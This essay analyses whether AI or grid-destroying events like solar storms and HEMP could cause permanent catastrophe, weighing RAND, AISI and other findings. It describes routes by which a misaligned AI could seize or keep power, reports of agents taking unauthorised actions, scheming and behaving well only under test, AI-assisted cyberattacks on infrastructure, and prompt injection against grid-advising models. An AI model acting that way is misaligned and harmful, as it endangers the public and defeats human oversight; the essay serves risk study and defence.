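Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. No AI system rules the survivors in this example, and a long blackout would switch off many of the AI systems that caused the collapse. People would face much the same task as after any other global infrastructure loss, though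 they would start with less trust in each other.

It is therefore a mistake to treat accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment as the same thing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under gradual loss of control and describes how capable AI could take people's jobs and leave them unable to afford to survive. It recommends managing AI's integration into society and making sure that people's needs are met. Such redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment, but people living on generous payments from an economy they could not influence would still be relatively disempowered.

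### Recovery against an adversary

Living in many scattered groups protects survivors against ordinary bad luck, but an adversary that could search for the groups would remove much of this protection. Rebuilding would also become dangerous, because power stations and radio transmitters are easy to detect. The groups most likely to survive might be those that stayed small, poor and hidden. If humanity had to live that way forever, it would have lost most of its potential even though some people survived.

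An AI system might let people live but stay in charge. Their loss of control would be permanent only if the system stayed in charge for an extraordinarily long time. Suppose people have the same small chance of regaining control each year. The table shows how likely they are to still lack control after different periods.

| Chance of regaining control each year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
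|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even if people had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of regaining their freedom each year, they would probably be free again within 10,000 years, a tiny fraction of the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable. The loss is permanent only if the yearly chance keeps shrinking towards zero, or if people die out before they succeed. No human empire has come close to ruling permanently, because rulers die, their heirs quarrel, and rivals grow strong beyond the border. An AI system would not age, and one that controlled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. These are good reasons to expect its rule to last longer, but they don't prove that it would never end.

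The claim that recovery would fail therefore depends on three premises: the system can defeat people who resist it, its goals will last, and it can manage without willing human labour.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI system could kill everyone. It did not count a collapse with survivors, and it left aside whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

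The team first considered nuclear war. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the warheads. People are too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

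Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, the same number as in the worst case that Luisa Rodriguez analysed. RAND's team thought a few thousand survivors could be enough for the species to recover. Engineered pathogens might be deadlier, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find them and kill them another way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not decide whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

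The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change would not go that far, since people could move as far as the poles. The team called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

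According to Vermeer, extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI system would need the objective of causing it, control over important physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and the ability to keep working after the people who maintained it were dead. The team thought that a system lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident.

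The report also considered combinations of disasters. A disease would not need to kill almost everyone if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. A small, weakened population could also die out in a later natural disaster.

Shortly afterwards, the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns about such risks, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND analysed the wrong first step, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system could similarly take control first and then, if its goals called for extinction, cause it by any method and at any speed.

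Commenters on the reply objected that it changes the subject from extinction to loss of control and offers no concrete strategy an AI system could use. The first objection is fair, because RAND deliberately asked a narrow question, but the reply still weakens RAND's conclusion. A system that already ruled the world would have little need to hide a chemical plant, and it could cause extinction without intending to, by using the planet in ways that people couldn't survive.

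The Dutch example can't show that an AI system would hold on to power after a takeover. Germany lost control of the Netherlands after five years because armies from other countries defeated it. A worldwide takeover would be more frightening because it would leave no outside army to defeat the AI.

RAND researchers have disagreed about how serious a threat AI is. The Debrief reported on an earlier panel at which two of them, Kalra and Welburn, did not consider AI an irreversible threat at the time, because humanity has always overcome great challenges. Two others, Boudreaux and Alstott, thought AI did threaten humanity's future and said extinction was not the only catastrophe to worry about. Humanity's record is good evidence that it can overcome plagues, famines and ice ages, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a nonhuman intelligent opponent, because it has never faced one.

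### Testing the three premises

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI system's effect on the world depends on its freedom to act, its access to tools and people, how long it keeps running, and how well it responds to opposition, as well as on its intelligence. A highly intelligent system in an isolated laboratory might achieve very little.

The usual reply to sceptics who say that AI is only software and has no body is that people can act for it, knowingly or not. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system could steal money and hire them. A system might start to gain influence this way, but it would need far more to defeat every government that tried to stop it, and other AI systems might be working for those governments. RAND has written a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but RAND assumes this capability in the scenario, which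 is therefore not evidence that any system will have it.

**Durable goals.** A system with an open-ended goal has a reason to stop anyone, including its own successors, from changing that goal, but it might not be able to. If it built more capable versions of itself, it would have to make sure they shared its goal, the same problem its human developers had failed to solve. Copies that ran for centuries in different places might develop different goals and fight each other, though an AI system could check its copies far more exactly than a human ruler can check the loyalty of his heirs. There is no evidence about goals on this timescale, since developers usually replace their systems within a few years.

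**Independence from human labour.** This premise looks weakest at present. AI needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. An AI system that killed these people before it could replace their labour would soon stop running. According to RAND's report, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if a pandemic killed enough people.

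A hostile AI system could wait for better robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might one day be enough to put millions of robots under such a system's control. But supply chains for advanced chips involve an enormous range of work, and robots that can walk around a warehouse are far from able to do all of it. The AI system could also keep people alive and make them work through pay or threats. It could then rule while still depending on people, but its workers could strike or sabotage its equipment, which would give them some chance of regaining control.

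The routes therefore need different premises.

| Outcome | Power to defeat resistance | Lasting goals | Independence from human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system causes extinction | Needed | Needed until the last survivors die | Needed |
| A misaligned system rules permanently | Needed | Needed indefinitely | Not needed if people can be made to work |
| People use AI in a single devastating attack | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
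| People use AI to rule permanently | Needed | Needed, in the rulers or their AI | Needed only for work that people might refuse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not needed in any one system | Not needed | Needed across most of the economy |

The single attack has the fewest requirements, and people would be most likely to recover from it. Gradual disempowerment is unusual because it could be permanent without a hostile or even a coherent opponent. Competition would drive it, so nobody could end it by defeating one machine.

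One of Kulveit's co-authors argues in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but survivors of an attack or an accumulative collapse would need stored food, spare parts and practical skills as much as they would after a solar storm.

### The evidence by late 2026

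Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, escaping oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The finding covers only systems that existed when the report was written, and developers have since released more capable ones.

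Axios also reported recent cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, acted autonomously and maliciously in ways people did not understand. Such cases make it harder to dismiss unauthorised action by AI as science fiction. The word "maliciously" may be misleading, though, because an agent can do serious harm by pursuing a task in a way its developers failed to rule out. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that developers have also observed a capacity for scheming and deception in their systems.

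These cases are evidence for the first of the three claims that Sienicki and Sienicki separate, that an AI system can cause harm its developers did not intend. They are much weaker evidence that the harm would spread across the world faster than people could contain it. They are hardly any evidence that people could never recover, because breaking a rule for an hour is very different from holding power against organised opposition for centuries.

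AI is contributing to its own development, which is another sign that its capabilities are growing. Sienicki and Sienicki describe systems that have automated stages of machine-learning research and improved some of the software and hardware used to train AI. People supplied the problems and the ways to check the answers, so these results don't show that AI can keep improving itself without help.

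Tests before release cannot settle the question either. A system may behave differently once it has new tools or permissions, and one that could recognise a test might behave well only during the test. Companies also looked poorly prepared in the grades that the Future of Life Institute published in the summer of 2025. Grey and Segerie report that none scored above a D for its plans to manage existential risks.

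The evidence for the full pathway would be stronger if an AI system kept itself running for months while its operators tried to remove it, or if robots could maintain a data centre and its power supply without people.

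## How does each threat change the other?

AI systems need electricity, and grid operators increasingly use AI, so each threat can make the other more or less likely. AI could help someone bring down a grid, and a long blackout would stop most work on AI. People might also cut the power to stop an AI system they could no longer control.

### AI as a cause of blackouts

At a 2018 workshop, Denkenberger named a cyberattack by narrow AI (AI built for a limited kind of task) as a third way the whole world could lose electricity, after solar storms and HEMPs. This was speculation then, but researchers can now measure parts of it.

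The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack simulated computer networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to take over the office network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but that it never completed Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the office network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower.

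The April failure reveals little about control systems, because the model got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems. The May result is more informative, but it consists of only three successes against one small simulated site. In both simulations, the model started with network access, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and none of the posts it had listed by late October 2026 announced a test on a simulated power grid.

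Findings in this area go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. AISI's spring results weaken that conclusion, at least for undefended networks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in AISI's comparison. If that gap holds, attackers everywhere will soon have models as capable as today's best closed ones.

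Real attackers have achieved less. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work, according to *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control systems without being told to look for one. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Dragos concluded that current models give intruders no new abilities against industrial equipment but help them notice it sooner.

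In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that hackers were using AI-generated tools against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States, including in the energy sector. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reports in *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* that the campaign consisted mainly of reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

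Even an attacker who reaches a controller may not do lasting damage. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, distinguishes access to a controller from sustained physical impact, because a command that the controller accepts may have no important effect on the machinery, or only a brief one. It is also easier to plan an attack than to carry one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports a claim by the security company Frenos that three leading commercial models drafted workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of simulated attempts. But Frenos supplied the models with information, and their plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access the models did not have.

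GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates how large an attack would have to be to do $100 billion of damage. Attackers would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI found no single technical obstacle. The hard part is organisation, because attackers would need to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

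Global infrastructure loss would be far larger still. Six months without power for half the world's population is about 104 billion person-weeks, roughly 1,000 times as many as a week without power for 100 million people. On that measure, the six-month outage would be about ten million times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack so far. To cause it, attackers would have to get into grids in many countries, with different equipment and operators. They would also have to do damage that lasted even after operators disconnected computers, switched to manual control and called on other countries for help.

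AI's biggest effect might be to make such an attack easier to organise. If one system could carry out the whole attack on one utility, attackers could run hundreds of copies, which would loosen the constraint that GovAI considers most important. Nobody has shown that AI can do this against defended grids.

Few attackers would want a worldwide blackout. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation holds them back outside active conflict. A misaligned AI that still needed data centres would cut off its own power by causing a worldwide blackout. A group that wanted civilisation to collapse would not have these reasons to hold back, but GovAI expects that AI that could enable low-skilled attackers to carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other fields.

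However, deterrence does not work against an attack that nobody chose. In simulations, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An accident like this could conceivably damage a grid, though it would be much harder for it to spread to many grids and keep them all down.

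The record so far is reassuring but short. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI to seriously disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026, and none did. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March. A senior energy official told McDonnell that the grid was becoming more exposed as it expanded to supply AI.

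### A blackout as a delay to AI

If industry collapsed, data centres would shut down once their backup fuel ran out. Chip factories would stop and could not restart until their suppliers did. Most AI researchers would be occupied with more urgent needs, such as finding food. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore expect that losing industrial civilisation would significantly delay AGI. The delay would probably outlast the blackout, because advanced chips depend on so many other industries that they would be among the last products to return.

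People who think AI is dangerous might welcome more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries agree to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely, but keep today's safe applications. Researchers could spend the extra years learning to control more capable systems.

A collapse would stop the safety research too. Survivors might return to AI a century later with no better idea of how to control it, so the collapse would have delayed the danger without reducing it. Countries that had just fought a nuclear war, or had blamed each other for a cyberattack, might well start a more reckless race than the one between today's companies, even if the collapse had ended that one. The weaker coordination and worse values that Denkenberger and colleagues fear after a collapse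 would add to the danger.

A simple sum shows how much good the delay would have to do. Suppose that, without a collapse, AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a collapse has a 1% chance of being permanent (both figures are invented). The collapse improves humanity's long-term prospects only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below *x*, where

1% + 99% × *x* = 10%

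so *x* is about 9.1%. If the rebuilt civilisation also loses 5% of its potential value because its institutions are worse, the later AI risk would have to be below about 4.3%. People would have to more than halve the risk, in harder conditions, just to break even. The sum also leaves out everyone who starved.

The case for a beneficial delay is even weaker for a regional blackout, which is the more likely kind. If a HEMP blacked out North America, companies and governments elsewhere could keep developing AI. Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether unaffected countries would help the victims, do nothing or conquer them. A country that had just lost its lead in AI might take more risks to catch up, and one that gained the lead might hurry to make it permanent. A regional disaster could therefore increase the risk from AI while barely delaying its development.

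### Cutting the power on purpose

People could also shut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI, a possibility Denkenberger and colleagues mention, citing a 2018 paper by Turchin and Denkenberger.

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses to an AI system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a HEMP, a global internet shutdown, and specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue system. Each could in principle be carried out quickly and without international agreement. According to a press summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable or effective, and that all three faced severe practical barriers and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The summary also warns of nuclear retaliation and describes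 a complete internet shutdown as nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences.

How long a HEMP would stop an AI system also depends on its disputed effects on the grid. If EPRI is right that grids would recover much as they have from earlier blackouts, the system could soon be running again wherever its computers had survived the pulse. If the EMP Commission is right, the system might stay off for months or years, but people would also be without water pumps and a food supply for that long. One HEMP would also leave most of the world unaffected, so a system with copies on several continents would survive unless someone detonated many weapons.

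Cutting the internet would leave the power on, and Denkenberger said in 2018 that losing the internet would be less bad than losing all electricity, though many industrial processes depend on the internet. Switching off particular data centres would do far less harm than either, but it would work only if people knew where the AI system was running and could reach every copy in time.

A government might not know whether it was fighting a rogue AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. A government that mistook a rival's attack for a rogue AI could needlessly black out its own country. If it used a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) over another country, that country would see it as a nuclear attack.

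*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Cutting the power makes sense only if control can still be regained. For the impossible cases, the paper recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack.

The cost of regaining control may be an enormous number of deaths, which can be weighed against the deaths it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the AI would otherwise kill everyone, and *w* the chance that cutting the power stops it. If the blackout itself kills a share *D* of the population, it saves lives on average only when

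*D* < *wp* / (1 − (1 − *w*)*p*)

The denominator is less than 1 because the AI would have killed some of the blackout's victims anyway. As the AI becomes more likely to kill them, the denominator falls, from 0.95 to 0.28 across the cases below. The table gives the largest acceptable death toll in each case, assuming a world population of 8 billion.

| Chance the AI would kill everyone | If cutting the power has a 20% chance of working | If it has a 50% chance of working |
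|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 million | 420 million |
| 50% | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 90% | 5.1 billion | 6.5 billion |

If an AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, a global blackout that killed a billion people would be worse than doing nothing, even with a 50% chance of stopping the AI. Leaders would need to be much surer of the danger before acting, but the blackout would become less likely to work the longer they waited for proof.

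Someone who counts only humanity's long-term potential would cut the power at a much lower risk of extinction. If a blackout has a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse and a 50% chance of stopping the AI, they would consider it justified once the chance of extinction passes 2%. At that point, someone counting lives would consider it justified only if it killed fewer than about 80 million people. Including the 5% loss from worse institutions raises the long-term threshold from 2% to about 11%, so even on this view the decision depends heavily on what the world would be like after the blackout.

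Shutting off electricity to stop a rogue AI could cause billions of deaths from hunger, even if the AI itself killed no one. Any comparison of the two threats has to count those deaths, whichever threat one blames for them. Preparing to feed people without electricity would also make a shutdown less deadly, and so more usable against a rogue AI.

### Relying on AI to run the grid

Grid operators must match electricity supply to demand at every moment. AI can improve their forecasts by finding patterns in weather, holidays and people's behaviour, sometimes for individual buildings, according to CSIS's *AI for the Grid*. Better forecasts help operators schedule reserves and avoid stress that could lead to blackouts.

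Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give attackers a new target when they are used to advise grid operators. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker could make such a model give unsafe or misleading advice through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the material the model reads.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of weakness in a simulated nuclear power station. Five AI agents acted as operators and had to maintain six critical safety functions while adversaries sent them messages and adapted to their responses. The same set of extra safeguards made attacks on one model less successful and attacks on another more successful, so a utility cannot assume that a defence that worked with one model will protect the next. The experiment does not show how often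 such attacks would succeed in a real control room, which would also have human staff and other safety equipment.

A fault in one control room would normally stay local, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures could become correlated if essential institutions relied on the same models or infrastructure. Suppose ten grids use different AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that causes a blackout. On average, one grid fails every ten years, and the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten instead use one system with a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once, the average number of blackouts stays the same, but all ten happen together, about once a century. Until the shared system failed, each utility's record would look equally safe in both cases.

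Sienicki and Sienicki's argument is conceptual, and scenarios are not much better evidence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario by RAND's Kalra and Boudreaux in which people rapidly adopt an AI system that reduces cyber incidents, and hospitals, ports and other infrastructure later slow drastically. The *Playbook* compares the possible economic damage to that of Hurricane Maria, which left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months and cost about $90 billion. It assumes the disruption stays within the United States, so even this scenario falls far short of global infrastructure loss.

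Dependence on AI would also make a deliberate shutdown harder. If operators could no longer balance a grid without AI, switching off a dangerous model could cause a blackout. Restarting the grid would be difficult too if the control software ran in a distant data centre that needed power from the same grid. Utilities can avoid this by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, but those skills fade without practice.

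AI could also help with repairs. An official at Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model of the power grid had done calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). That speed could help engineers find a safe order for reconnecting a damaged network. AISI notes that defenders have also reported big advances in using AI to find software weaknesses, which could let them fix them before an attack.

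None of this evidence is about physical repair. Suppose a grid needs a week of calculations and ten months to build and install new transformers. Making the calculations 4,000 times faster cuts the week to about two and a half minutes, but the grid still stays down for ten months. AI would help much more after a blackout that left the equipment intact, if the computers running it had their own power.

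## Are these the same kind of catastrophe?

The answer depends on how one classifies catastrophes. Suppose a solar storm blacks out most of the world for a year, or an AI system causes an equally large and long blackout by attacking the software that runs the grids, or an AI system takes permanent control of the world without killing anyone. Sorting by effects groups the two blackouts together, while sorting by causes groups the two AI cases together. Researchers have proposed several classifications, and each treats these three cases differently.

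### How the catastrophe ends

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never reach what he called posthumanity, a stage with abilities far beyond those of humans today. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value.

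A year-long blackout is a crunch if industry never recovers, but it fits none of these categories if industry does. The classification is the same whether the sun or an AI system caused the blackout.

The bloodless takeover is harder to place because its category depends on what the AI system does with its power. Moore (2016), explaining Bostrom's categories for a general audience, calls permanent rule by a badly designed superintelligence a shriek, and calls it a bang if such a system kills everyone. But if the system kept people at their present level of technology, the result would be more like a crunch. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives social or government pressure that ends technological development as an example of a crunch, and an AI ruler could apply such pressure. A takeover so gradual that a rich civilisation slowly lost what it valued would be closer to a whimper.

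Ord's three outcomes are easier to apply because they don't depend on an idea of posthumanity. Either blackout could lead to unrecoverable collapse, and the takeover could lead to unrecoverable dystopia if life under the AI system had little value. Grey and Segerie note an argument that unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. On that view, neither blackout is likely to be existential.

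This comparison is a little unfair, however, because in the example the takeover is permanent by assumption, while the blackouts end after a year. A takeover that people reversed after a year would not be existential either.

### What fails, and how the failure spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the harm. A system is critical if disrupting it could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems range from the physical environment and the human body to food supplies, health care and electricity networks. The technological systems matter mainly because they support such a large population.

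Whether a solar storm or an AI system's attack causes the blackout, electricity fails first, then water and food. But a solar storm is a natural event large enough to affect the whole planet directly, while an AI system's attack would spread through computer networks, perhaps as a worm that copies itself.

Prevention would also fail at different points. Utilities might neglect to protect transformers from the currents a solar storm induces, whereas an AI attack might succeed because utilities left vulnerabilities in their software or a developer released a system it could not control. Some institutional failures could still be common to both. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the regulators of Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Pry makes a similar complaint about the American grid, where he says utilities regulate themselves through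 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body.

The bloodless takeover barely fits this scheme. Avin and colleagues are concerned with disasters that could kill a significant part of the population, and if everyone stays fed and healthy, no critical system has clearly failed. Saying that people who no longer govern themselves have not survived "in their current form" would stretch a definition meant for physical survival. The scheme does cover violent uses of AI, since weaponised AI is one of its eight example scenarios. A solar storm is not among the eight, though Avin and colleagues say their list is far from complete.

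### Where people could stop it

A third approach starts from the chances to intervene. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. The chance of extinction from a given risk is

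*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

Nobody can stop a solar storm, but protecting transformers might prevent a blackout. Spare transformers and restart plans would help with the response, and stored food would add resilience. Preventing an AI-caused blackout requires secure software and control over AI systems. Once the power is off, though, people need much the same things in both cases. The paper's advice against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer applies to both blackouts.

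Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify attacks on weak points in global infrastructure as "leverage risks", because a small action does enormous damage in very few steps. This leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step can help a great deal. If a blackout eventually led to extinction, it would probably be a "capability risk", in which society permanently loses an ability it needs and dies out later, perhaps after thousands of years.

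The paper's own AI example is an "agency risk", in which an AI agent kills everyone to stop people from interfering with its goals. Agency risks can defeat resilience because the agent can anticipate how people will try to survive. The paper covers only extinction, not other existential risks, so its last layer does not include the bloodless takeover. Letting *e* stand for the chance that people never regain control would include it.

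In practice, the formula means that the best factor to work on is the one that is easiest to halve, and a factor close to 100% is usually hard to reduce. Suppose a worldwide AI takeover had a 95% chance of being permanent (an invented figure). Halving that would require a reliable way to remove a system that already ruled people, so it would probably be easier to halve the chance of a takeover. If a global blackout had only a 2% chance of becoming a permanent collapse, better food plans might well halve that chance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers when the budget is large enough, but they don't say how to divide money between different risks.

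### Weaknesses instead of hazards

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think researchers pay too much attention to spectacular dangers and too little to the weaknesses that make people vulnerable to them. They write

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the danger from outside, the vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings can't withstand the shaking. Liu and colleagues put no numbers into the equation, so it is a guide to what to look for rather than a way to calculate risk.

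Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air, while others result from omission, negligence or intention. They list centralised, uniform electricity grids, which solar flares could damage, under negligence. An AI that caused a blackout would exploit the same grids. It might also use flaws they list under intention, such as security holes that intelligence agencies knowingly leave in infrastructure software.

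The paper also lists misaligned AI under intention, which is odd because misalignment is by definition unintended. The weakness that would allow a bloodless takeover is better described as society's dependence on AI systems it cannot safely switch off, and that dependence would usually come from negligence.

| Scheme | Solar-storm blackout | AI-caused blackout | Bloodless AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
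| Outcome (Bostrom) | Crunch, if industry never returns | Crunch, if industry never returns | Shriek, crunch or whimper |
| Outcome (Ord) | Unrecoverable collapse, if industry never returns | Unrecoverable collapse, if industry never returns | Unrecoverable dystopia, if life has little value |
| System that fails (Avin and colleagues) | Electricity, then water and food | Electricity, then water and food | None clearly |
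| How it spreads (Avin and colleagues) | Naturally, across the planet | Through computer networks | Probably through computer networks |
| Main form of prevention (after Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | Protected transformers | Secure software and control of AI | Control of AI |
| Weakness (after Liu and colleagues) | Centralised grids | Centralised grids and insecure software | Dependence on AI |

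The AI-caused blackout has more in common with the takeover before it starts and with the solar-storm blackout afterwards.

### Two meanings of "existential threat"

Existential-risk researchers and people who warn about EMP often mean different things by "existential threat." When Pry told Congress that EMP attacks and solar storms were existential threats, he was talking about the survival of the American people. Existential-risk researchers use the term for the loss of humanity's whole future.

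Bostrom's 2002 grid of risks distinguishes threats to one group from threats to humanity. He calls a disaster "local terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples one group, as genocide does. In his view, a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, but it might be a local terminal risk for the cities most likely to be hit. Similarly, a HEMP attack that permanently ended the United States would be terminal for that country but not for humanity. If the survivors rebuilt the country, perhaps with foreign help, the attack would not be terminal even for the nation, however many people had died.

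The national meaning of "existential" is reasonable at a congressional hearing, since a government is responsible for its own citizens first, but conclusions based on that meaning don't automatically apply to global risks, or vice versa. Even if an EMP attack could destroy the United States, it would not necessarily rank beside human extinction as a global risk. A low global ranking would not justify the US government ignoring the threat, either. AI can also be existential in the national sense, for example if it helped an enemy conquer a country permanently while the rest of the world carried on.

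Pry also claimed that a repeat of the 1859 solar storm would bring down grids worldwide and put billions of lives at risk. Many engineers would dispute that, but even if it is true, the storm would be existential in the researchers' sense only if civilisation never recovered.

### Can a regional pulse be an existential risk?

In an online discussion, a reader asked how an EMP attack could be an existential risk when the pulse is largely limited by line of sight and reaches a continent at most. The writer who had called it existential agreed that such attacks were "merely catastrophic" in themselves.

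The objection is sound for a single pulse, but it does not cover a severe solar storm, many weapons detonated around the world, or indirect effects. Denkenberger and colleagues say that losing industry could be an existential risk factor. A blackout on one continent could be one too, because it could weaken the world's defences against other threats.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they crashed, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes apart from planes taking off. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that even a minor shock can start a collapse if a society is fragile enough.

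Their formula shows how much a risk factor might matter. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global, and a 1% chance of then causing extinction. The overall extinction risk is 0.02%. Now suppose a blackout leaves a continent unable to track cases or make vaccines, which raises the chance of global spread to 40% and the chance of extinction after that to 2%. The overall risk becomes 0.08%, four times as high. But if the pandemic has only a 5% chance of coinciding with such a blackout, the possibility of a blackout adds 0.003 percentage points to the overall risk. These figures are invented, and a real assessment would have to add up the blackout's effects on many other dangers, including war and AI.

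The reply therefore shows that a regional pulse could contribute to existential risk, but not that it would contribute much. Regional wars and poor global governance are also risk factors. Bostrom also sets a low standard for calling something a risk, since he requires only that we cannot rule out the bad outcome. By that standard, an EMP attack is probably an existential risk, but so are many other things. It is more useful to ask how large each risk is.

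### How official lists sort the threats

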